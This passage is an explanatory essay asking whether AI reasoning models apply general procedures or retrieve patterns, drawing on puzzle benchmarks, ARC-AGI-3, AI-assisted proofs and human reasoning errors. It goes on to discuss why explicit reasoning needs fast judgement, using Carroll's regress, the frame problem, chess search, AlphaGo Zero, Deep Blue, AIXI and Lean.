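Size is another thing that shouldn't matter much to a general procedure. Someone who knows how to do long multiplication can use the same method on longer numbers, although she will make more slips. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used this idea to test reasoning models at Apple. They chose four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

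| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checkers Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue pieces in a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Depends on the boat |
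| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, the model it was built from. On small puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds got almost nothing right. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their token limit.

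Two further results seemed to point to retrieval. Models given the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping still failed at about the same puzzle size. Claude also made around 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but only about four in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web.

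Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the collapse came from the design of the experiments. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Shojaee and colleagues marked models wrong for not solving an unsolvable puzzle. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens at about 10 tokens per move, and the models had a limit of 64,000.

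The first objection is clearly right, but the token limit explains less. Most models failed before the puzzle reached nine disks, and even nine disks take only 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen answered that models may stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Several models usually produced a correct program when asked for one that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Writing a program for Tower of Hanoi is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have retrieved the solution.

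A model could have a general procedure and still fail on long puzzles because of occasional slips. If it gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time, it will complete five disks without an error 97% of the time, eight disks 77% of the time and ten disks 36% of the time. A score that falls as disks are added therefore doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the procedure, and the pattern of errors is more informative.

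### What the reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and limited River Crossing to cases that have solutions. With a boat that holds four, the model reliably solved River Crossing for 100 pairs, which takes up to 200 moves. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, which can be solved in far fewer ways. So the early failures on River Crossing don't show that long solutions are the problem.

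On Tower of Hanoi, however, the model began to fail at around eight disks, even though Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time so that the length of the answer couldn't be the obstacle. When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together, they struggled with as few as four disks. They often made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

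In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) looked at where the errors occur. They gave models the best strategy in the prompt and asked for one move at a time, with no record of earlier moves. In Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had a low error rate throughout. In Checkers Jumping, most moves caused almost no errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting among repeated attempts didn't help on these moves, because the model kept making the same mistake.

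Random errors would not produce this pattern. The hard moves also differed from one model to another, which suggests that the difficulty came from what each model had learned rather than from the puzzle. A model that applied the given strategy the same way to every position should not have had its own set of hard positions.

But the models often recovered when they looked ahead. Whenever their first attempts disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had them continue for eight moves from nearby positions and took a vote. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, while the one-move method failed on puzzles with more than 11. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 pieces on each side, which take 323 moves. Some of the mistakes therefore came from judging a position in isolation.

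Bubeck, who blames Apple's results on a training quirk in older models, told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. None of these reruns used a model that recent, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), by Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, tests models, including a later OpenAI model, on a different task. The task uses a hidden function made of many terms. Each term equals 1 only if a particular switch is on and three particular digits, out of twelve, are all 1. The function's output shows whether an odd number of terms equal 1. The model sees the terms found so far and 32 examples, and has to find the next term. A random guess at that term's three digits has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

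To find the next term, the model has to work out the effect of all the known terms on each example and remove it. The method is the same for any number of terms, but more terms make the calculation longer. Each cell shows correct answers out of completed attempts.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol running code | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
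| 127 | 3/100 | 50/50 | 3/100 | 49/50 |
| 255 | 1/100 | 44/46 | 0/100 | 49/50 |

Scores on long problems can still collapse in models released after GPT-5.5, at least on this task. These models can write down a general procedure as a program, so the collapse doesn't show that they lack one. With 127 known terms and 32 examples, a model must work out 4,064 values. If it got each one right 99.9% of the time, it would get them all right less than 2% of the time.

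Having the program is not enough, though. Koplow and colleagues let two smaller models solve one step by running code, then gave them the next step with the successful program still in view but no way to run it. Neither did better than chance. Apple similarly found that giving a model the method doesn't help. In both studies, the difficulty was in carrying out the steps.

### Approximate retrieval

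Subbarao Kambhampati attributes both the successes and the failures of reasoning models to "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which he told Quanta Magazine falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In his view, the chain of thought helps the model recall pieces of working, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory, and the model combines those pieces into a plausible result.

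Kambhampati thinks this would explain why models have improved most in mathematics and programming. Developers can check answers in those fields automatically, so they can train models on more examples of working that led to correct answers. He thinks the models probably don't learn the underlying algorithm most of the time. If so, newer models would solve longer problems because their training covered longer ones.

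His hypothesis makes different predictions from the idea that models apply general procedures with occasional slips:

| Change to the problem | Approximate retrieval | General procedure with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wording, same structure | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| More steps | Failure beyond the lengths covered in training | A decline that follows from the error rate per step |
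| An unfamiliar object or rule | The model treats it like a familiar one | The model works out how it behaves |

Gemini 3 Pro's performance on disguised block puzzles is evidence against approximate retrieval, while the hard moves in Checkers Jumping are evidence for it. These mixed results may mean that models have procedures that are general in some respects and depend on content in others.

The word "approximate" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A mathematician remembers theorems and techniques and adapts them to new problems, and most people would call that reasoning. If a model can retrieve pieces of working and combine them correctly in ways nobody has tried, it is unclear how retrieval here differs from reasoning. To make the hypothesis more precise, one would have to say how much a problem can differ from the training examples before retrieval fails. Koplow and colleagues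 argue that nobody can reliably measure this difference for ordinary problems, because the training data are unknown and most problems can be broken down in a huge number of ways.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't retrieve the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, a question now called the unit distance problem. With sides of one unit, the four corners of a square give four such pairs, and the four corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. For large numbers of points, most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible.

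In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose reasoning model had disproved this. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that improves on the grid by a factor that grows like a fixed power of *n*. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, in Quanta Magazine, calls the problem simple to explain and mathematically deep.

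This is strong evidence against the simplest form of retrieval, since a model that repeated the claims about the problem in its training text would have given the wrong answer. But the model may have found the arrangement by combining known techniques, as mathematicians often do, and the published proof doesn't show how the model chose them.

Progress on the Riemann hypothesis shows more clearly how much such work can draw on earlier research. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic described how an employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove it. Claude failed, but it built on decades of work by mathematicians to raise the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. A proof of the full hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

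A proof's history matters when we use the proof as evidence about a model's reasoning. In September, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. According to *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, in Scientific American, mathematicians had been sharing rumours about where the proof came from, and OpenAI has denied all the allegations. The proof is equally valid wherever its ideas came from, but a model that was given the main idea would have done less of the reasoning.

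Long proofs are also hard to explain as luck. One false step can ruin a proof, so a model that made even occasional mistakes would need a way to find and repair them. Kambhampati points out that ordinary software often does this by checking a model's output. But Bubeck denied that the model had relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, for the unit distance proof. If he is right, the model did much of the checking itself.

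These proofs don't show whether a model would still succeed if the problem were changed slightly. One success doesn't show how it would do on a hundred similar problems. A model can prove a famous theorem and still fail on a simple variation of an easy puzzle. Companies also have more reason to announce the problems their models solve than the ones they fail to solve.

### Games without instructions

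ARC-AGI-3 tests how a system performs when it isn't given the rules. It consists of small interactive games with no instructions or stated goal, so a player has to experiment to find out what each action does. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%.

Some early failures looked like retrieval of the wrong pattern. According to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, GPT-5.5 correctly identified that objects in one game moved as mirror images, but then kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi without settling on the mirror rule. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle too soon, and confidently built a wrong theory.

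By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The games are not standard exercises with published solutions, so these scores are hard to explain if models can only match familiar cases. The scores don't show how the model finds the rules, since it may try patterns from games it knows and drop the ones that fail. But people may well do that too, and a system that drops a theory because of what it observes is revising an intermediate conclusion.

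In July, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), from OpenAI, described a similar gap between setups for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's setup let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one turn to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model got past the first level on the official setup, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six on OpenAI's. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out the same things again. Low scores on the official setup were therefore partly due to models losing their intermediate conclusions rather than being unable to form them.

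Strong models can still fail when a task has unfamiliar rules. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 mazes. Some contained keys and doors, which work much as they do in other games. Others had a switch that opens a distant gate when the player stands on it and uses the "toggle" action. Astra solved 11 of the 15 mazes without a switch and Opus solved 7, but neither solved any of the 35 mazes with one.

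The models' mistakes fit Kambhampati's prediction closely. Astra tried 63 times to pick up a switch as if it were a key, and tried to toggle the gate as if it were a door. It never toggled a switch while standing on it. Opus made the same two mistakes. It also tried 570 times to pick up a key from the next square, although in these mazes the player has to stand on the key. In MiniGrid, a widely used set of maze games, players pick up keys from the next square.

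The mazes had only one unfamiliar mechanism, so its appearance may have caused some of the trouble. The models also saw only pictures of the last few moves, with no description of what had changed. On a separate set of mazes, three older models solved 27 of 45 with a written description and 5 without one. Nobody has tested people on these mazes, so it is hard to say how obvious the switch should have been.

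### People match patterns too

People don't always pass invariance tests either. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios and asked which of two endings was more likely. In one scenario, Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Chicago is still north of Ali, and so would a painting be in its place. But people were right about 64% of the time for distant things such as cities and 58% for nearby things such as paintings.

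People answered correctly 71% of the time overall. Almost everyone knew that soup on a stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on, but when the soup was on the table instead, people often failed to say that it would get colder. Models tended to make the same mistakes. For one of them, Google's small Gemma 4 12B, the average score on each type of question had a correlation of 0.89 with people's scores.

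In a second group of 70 people, those who had got a question wrong often got it wrong again later, and some defended their answer, so the errors were not just lapses of attention. Some of the questions are a little ambiguous, but that doesn't explain why changing one irrelevant word made a difference.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models and found some units that respond to a scenario's particular content and others that respond to its abstract structure. The content-sensitive units were mainly responsible for the models' resemblance to people. They conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models. The conclusion is less secure for people, since nobody can run the same experiment on a human brain, and similar mistakes can have different causes. The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 (90% correct) and GPT-5.2 (87% correct), matched people's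 errors less closely than Gemma did.

Still, the results undermine the common argument that a system which makes content-dependent mistakes can't be reasoning. Lupyan found in 2013 that people who can correctly explain what makes a number even sometimes judge 798 to be odd, and that many who classify it correctly call it "less even" than 400. They know the general rule, but the digits 7 and 9 still affect their judgments. Likewise, a language model's failure on a reworded problem shows that its procedure is sensitive to content, but not that it lacks a general procedure.

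## Whether explicit reasoning can do without fast judgement

Studdiford and Lupyan concluded that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching, but this reliance may only be a weakness of people and current models. An engineer could still hope to build a system that reaches every conclusion by explicit steps, as the division program does for primes. Philosophers and computer scientists have given three arguments that a general-purpose system also needs fast judgement, meaning conclusions reached without working through steps. The arguments concern the nature of inference, the choice of what to think about, and the amount of computation needed to look ahead.

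### Why a premise can't do the work of a step

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is a comic dialogue about an argument from Euclid's geometry:

- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are each equal to a third length.
- (Z) Those two sides are therefore equal.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. Months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

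If every step needed a further premise to license it, nobody would ever draw a conclusion, so a reasoner must take some steps without one. In *Created Already In Motion*, Yudkowsky (2008) says the Tortoise lacks a process that adds Y to a mind's beliefs whenever they include X and "if X then Y". A rock also lacks this process, and writing more premises on it won't help. A commenter objected that the mind would then need a second process to start the first, and so on, but a process that is already running doesn't need to be started.

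A programmer can build this process with one instruction:

whenever the list contains X and "if X then Y", add Y

Given "A and B" and C, the program adds Z. Nobody trained it, and it has no impression of how plausible Z is. So the regress shows that every reasoner, however much time it has, needs some built-in steps, but not that any reasoner needs learned intuition.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a similar answer to a related regress. Gilbert Ryle had argued that acting intelligently can't always require thinking about rules first, because thinking about rules is itself something people do intelligently. Fodor replied that a computer translates its programs into a machine language, which its circuits carry out without further translation. Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, objects that a rule is a standard that a performance can fail to meet. A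 cook who pours in a cup of milk has failed to follow a recipe that specifies a tablespoon, whereas a circuit just does what physics makes it do. This is a good reason to doubt that a circuit follows rules in the way a person does. But the program still adds Z, so the objection doesn't bring back the regress.

Pavese's *Reasoning and Presuppositions* (2021) stops the regress without giving up the taking condition. She compares reasoning to a ball dispenser. The ball is the input, and the dispenser's slope helps determine where the ball comes out without being another input. Likewise, taking the premises to support the conclusion could be part of the structure of reasoning instead of an extra premise. On this view the program may not be reasoning, since it has no attitude towards its premises that could be justified or unjustified. But her account doesn't require that attitude to come from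 intuition.

A similar regress seems to lead more directly to intuition. *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), a set of class notes, considers a rule for recognising plants. The rule mentions leaves and bark, which need their own rules, and eventually one must recognise some things without a rule. If so, one might as well recognise plants without a rule. But a camera can end this regress by measuring the brightness of each point, and whether a system should start from these measurements or from whole plants is a practical question.

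A system with built-in inference steps also needs some way to select which steps are worth taking, a problem that Carroll's dialogue doesn't raise. From "391 = 17 × 23", for example, logic allows the conclusion "391 = 17 × 23 or it is raining", and infinitely many others like it.

### Choosing what to consider

The relevance argument grew out of a technical difficulty in early AI called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with a program that has rules for what painting an object does and what moving it does. If the program paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, it can't deduce that the object is still blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. Programmers could add a rule for each property that each action doesn't change, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000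 rules. Researchers have largely solved this version with a default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Philosophers saw a wider problem in deciding what is relevant. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. It has to update its beliefs about where the cup is, and where the spoon is if there was one in the cup, but not about the room's temperature. What matters also depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning, it matters that the shelf is clear. Fodor thought that any fact might turn out to be relevant to any other, and compared the robot's problem to Hamlet's, which was "when to stop thinking". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, argued that rules for relevance lead to a regress, because to apply the right rule the robot must recognise its context,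 and to do that it must already know which features of the situation are relevant.

Most of the relevance argument is about computing time, because with enough time the robot could check every fact instead of selecting some. If it has a million facts and checks a million per second, this takes one second. But facts often matter only in combination. At the same rate, checking all of the roughly 500 billion pairs would take almost six days, and checking the roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ sets of three would take more than 5,000 years.

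Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows from given premises in standard logic. A system that searches for a proof will eventually find one if it exists, but if there isn't one, it may search forever. Even with unlimited time, the system therefore needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on proving that further search is useless. A fixed rule, such as giving up after an hour, would do this without intuition.

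Hand-written rules can also limit what a robot considers. Many programs use the "sleeping dog" strategy, which changes only the beliefs that an action directly concerns and leaves the rest alone. A robot that used it might forget the spoon. Defenders reply that people forget things too, and *On Fodor's Problem* adds that there is no reason to expect one person, thinking alone for seconds or minutes, to do what science can do. That is a fair answer to the demand for perfection, but Fodor objected that the strategy still doesn't explain where to draw the boundary.

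Language models learn to distinguish relevant information from irrelevant information. Attention lets the network process all of its input, though only briefly, without first looking up a rule for the context. This avoids Dreyfus's regress, which concerns explicit rules. But attention doesn't always pick out what is relevant. For example, the models that Balesni and colleagues trained failed to combine facts that they could recall separately.

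### The cost of looking ahead in chess

The amount of computation that explicit reasoning requires is easiest to see in chess, where the rules are exact and both players can see the whole position. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so each half-move (a move by one side) multiplies the number of possible lines by about 35. The last column uses the speed of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) reports that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov examined about two.

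| Half-moves ahead | Lines | Time at 200 million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 6 millionths of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 0.008 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 9 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 hours |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 160 days |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 535 years |

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible lines of play, assuming 30 legal moves per position and 40 moves by each side. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This is an understatement, since the division gives about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

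Some games have a shortcut that makes both search and intuition unnecessary. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can check a position by writing the size of each pile in binary, one above the other. If every column contains an even number of 1s, the player to move is losing. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has a single 1, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of 3, which makes the count in every column even. Nobody knows a shortcut like this for chess. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to solve versions of chess on ever larger boards grows exponentially, but their proof doesn't apply to the ordinary board.

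A chess program can skip many lines of play without changing its answer. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level and then considers another. If the first reply it examines wins the program's queen for nothing, it can ignore the other 34 replies, because the move is already worse. This method, called alpha-beta search, skips the most positions when the program examines the best moves first. With perfect ordering, looking 12 half-moves ahead takes about 3.7 billion positions instead of 3.4 × 10¹⁸, or 18 seconds instead of 535 years. With the worst ordering, the method saves no time but still gives the same answer. Good guesses about which moves to try first can therefore make the search almost a billion times faster.

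### Joining learned judgement to search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2017, used a neural network to make such guesses. It played Go, a board game with many more legal moves per turn than chess. In one forward pass, the network takes in a position and outputs a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is an estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

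To choose a move, the program repeats these steps, 1,600 times per move during training:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the highest-scoring moves until it reaches a position it hasn't yet examined.
2. It runs the network once on that position to get a policy and a value.
3. It adds the value to the running average of every move on the path that led there, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

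The score in the first step is

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is its policy probability, *n* is the number of visits to the move, *N* is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. The second part is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has neglected. Here is an invented example with *c* = 1 and *N* = 100:

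| Move | *P* | *n* | *Q* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The search visits B next, although the policy preferred A. Move C did badly on its only visit, but its bonus grows while the search visits other moves. After 400 visits in total, the bonus would be 1.00, enough for the search to visit C again. With unlimited rounds, the search would examine every move as often as needed, and the policy would affect only the order. But if there are only 1,600 rounds, the search may never visit a brilliant move that the policy gives a probability of one in 10,000.

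### How strong judgement is without search

Silver and colleagues also tested the network alone by always playing the move its policy ranked highest. Their ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 10 to 1.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| The AlphaGo that beat European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
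| The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone was thus almost as strong as a program that had used search to beat a professional 5–0. *Intuition, reasoning, and search* (2023) rounds the ratings to 3,000 and 5,000 and concludes that the network is a grandmaster by intuition alone, but these are Go ratings, which can't be read as chess ratings. The unrounded ratings differ by 2,130 points, so the network alone would be expected to score about one point in 200,000 games against the same network with search.

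In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind built a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess without search. They used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to rate the moves in 10 million games, and trained the network to predict about 15 billion of these ratings. The network rates each legal move in one pass and plays the one it rates highest. Against people in fast online games, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster strength.

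Against other programs, the network's rating was only about 2,300, probably partly because people resign lost games while programs play on. When several moves were all almost certain to win, the network could switch between them without ever delivering checkmate, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose in some of those positions. The network also received only the current position, so it couldn't detect when it was about to repeat an earlier position and allow a draw.

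Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers later matched the playing strength of Ruoss's network with about a thirtieth of the computation per position. John Schultz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model to supply the moves and values for a search, and reached grandmaster strength while examining about as many positions per move as a human grandmaster. Even without an explicit search, networks may still look ahead. Jenner and colleagues found signs of a move two turns later inside a single pass of Leela Chess Zero, so part of what looks like intuition may be a short hidden search.

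### Search as a teacher

AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters and learned without human games. Its network guides a search, which usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices, and the improved network guides the next round of searches. Thomas Anthony and colleagues, who developed a version of this method for the board game Hex, call it expert iteration.

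For each position, training reduces

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

along with a small penalty on large parameters. In the first term, *z* is the game's actual result (1 or −1) and *v* is the value that the network predicted. In the second, *π*(*a*) is the share of visits that the search gave to move *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the network's policy for it. If the policy gave move B 30% and the search gave it 65% of its visits, training raises the policy for B. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

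*Reasoning was not made for Deduction* applies the same idea to science. Chess players and mathematicians can explore only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and they need intuition to choose which. The essay argues that reasoning mainly serves to produce new experience from which intuition can learn, as Einstein's thought experiments did. This describes AlphaGo Zero's training well, but the program also relied on search during play. Even after it had learned from millions of games played with search, its rating fell by more than 2,000 points when it had to move without searching.

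Engineers have tried to turn written reasoning into direct answers in the same way. (Developers also use "distillation" to mean training a small model to write out a larger model's chains of thought, which keeps the steps.) Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained models on problems with written working, then gradually removed the working during training. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any working, while ordinary training on answers alone failed beyond four digits. On the school word problems of GSM8K, Mistral 7B got just over half right without written steps and about two-thirds right with them.

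The model doesn't quite multiply in a single pass, since it writes the product one digit at a time and each digit takes another pass. Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta tried a simpler method, training a model directly on the final answers of its slower procedure. This raised accuracy at joining the last letters of a list of words from 30% to 98%, but failed to distil chains of thought for mathematics problems.

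A model distilled to answer without writing out its steps can lose more than accuracy. A reader can no longer find the line where a calculation went wrong, and the model can't extend its working when a problem is longer than those in training. Distillation also doesn't remove the limits on how many sequential steps a model can compute in a single pass.

### Was Deep Blue's evaluation a judgement?

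Deep Blue is the usual example of a machine that succeeded by calculation alone. In 1965, Dreyfus argued that chess players first "zero in" on a promising part of the board, such as an undefended rook, and only then start "counting out" moves and replies. Many people later reported that he had said computers would never play good chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, traced part of this story to his accurate remark that one early program had lost to a 10-year-old. But Dreyfus did think that nobody could write explicit rules for an expert's ability to zero in.

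For a long time Shannon seemed to be right about the rules but wrong about their importance. He had recommended a selective program that would skip what he called "totally pointless variations". According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, such programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms allowed programs that examined every move to overtake them. Examining every move was safer because a crude selection could miss something important.

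But even a program that examines every move has to stop somewhere. After 12 half-moves, hardly any line has reached checkmate, so without some way to compare unfinished positions, nearly all moves would look equal. Shannon's answer was a formula, which in a simplified form is

*f* = 9*Q* + 5*R* + 3(*B* + *N*) + *P* − 0.5*W* + 0.1*M*

Each letter stands for White's number of queens, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns, weak pawns or legal moves, minus Black's. If White has an extra knight, two more weak pawns and five fewer legal moves, *f* = 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so White is somewhat ahead. Shannon said the approach involved "something of the nature of judgement". The formula can go badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. When White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, it puts White nine points ahead, and only searching another half-move corrects the error.

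Deep Blue's chips scored positions with an elaborate formula of about 8,000 features, which its builders had chosen with help from grandmasters. This was fast judgement, except that it was designed by people rather than learned. It produced a score without looking ahead, and the search used that score without being able to inspect or revise the reasons for it. Deep Blue therefore shows only that a strong player can do without *learned* judgement, not without judgement altogether.

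Deep Blue also relied on human judgement more directly. Martin and Williams describe how it used 700,000 stored grandmaster games. If the current position had occurred before, the program gave a bonus to moves that strong players had chosen and that had led to wins. Sometimes it played such a move without searching. Learned judgement has since replaced the hand-made kind in chess. Stockfish, which still searches tens of millions of positions a second, added a small neural network for evaluation in 2020, and its developers removed the hand-written formula in 2024.

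Logic solvers are a better example of reasoning with very little judgement. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues proved that one can colour the whole numbers up to 7,824 red or blue so that no three with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ colourings of 7,825 numbers, but the solver used exact rules to discard vast groups of them at once, and it finished in two days on 800 processors, producing a 200-terabyte proof. It still relied on hand-designed rules of thumb to choose which number to colour next, and a poor choice could have made the task hopeless.

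### What unlimited computation would change

With unlimited computation, a chess program could follow every line of play to the end, so it would need neither a policy nor an evaluation. Shannon imagined two such players who sit down, survey the pieces, and immediately agree that one has won or that the game is a draw.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends this ideal to every environment. It is a mathematical definition of an agent that doesn't know the rules in advance. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives a program of length *l* binary digits the weight

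2^(−*l*)

A 10-digit program thus counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-digit one. AIXI then calculates the future rewards of every possible course of action under each program and takes the action with the highest weighted average reward. It doesn't need quick impressions of what is relevant, because it considers everything.

Nobody can build AIXI, since no procedure can determine in general which programs will ever produce an output. Hutter defined a version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps, so choosing one action takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps. If *l* is 100, enough for about a dozen letters of text, there are about 10³⁰ programs, and checking a billion a second would take 40 trillion years.

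Even AIXI has a starting point that it doesn't reason its way to. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of language can make AIXI behave arbitrarily badly. For example, it may expect disaster from any experiment so strongly that it never tries one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Every green emerald that anyone has seen is also "grue", meaning green before some future date and blue afterwards, so something other than these observations must lead us to expect green emeralds rather than grue ones. Both cases require a built-in preference, much as Carroll's requires built-in steps. Fast judgement is a separate requirement, which applies to any agent with limited time but not to AIXI.

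Chess may understate how much explicit reasoning needs fast judgement. Conjecture's post on direct and amortised optimisation notes that a tree search can play chess from the rules alone, while a purely learned player would need millions of games. But search has worked less well when there are very many possible actions, when chance plays a part, or when some of the situation is hidden. Everyday life also has no rule book for predicting what an action will lead to. A robot comparing ways to calm an angry customer has to predict what the customer will do, and that prediction will also be a fast judgement unless the robot can work out human behaviour from first principles.

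### Proofs that Lean can check

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. A small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from its built-in rules, so it meets Carroll's requirement without any intuition, but it doesn't find the steps. To prove in Lean that some number between 1 and 391 divides 391, one can supply the number 17, and Lean will confirm that it works. This example has only 389 candidates, but many proofs need a number, formula or construction chosen from an infinite range.

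Lean's main library contains more than 200,000 proved theorems, any of which might be relevant to a new proof. A program that tried every sequence of ten would have to check about 10⁵³ sequences, even if each theorem could be applied in only one way. Given unlimited time, a program could still find any proof that exists by checking every possible text in order of length.

DeepMind's AlphaProof used much the same method as AlphaGo Zero. A network proposes steps and estimates how much of the proof remains, a search explores the proposals, Lean rejects any that break the rules, and the network learns from the proofs that succeed. DeepMind trained it on about 80 million problems, most of which another model had translated from ordinary mathematical language. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants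 solved. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. On hard problems, AlphaProof first generated variations of the problem and trained on them, so part of that time went into improving the network's judgement for a single question.

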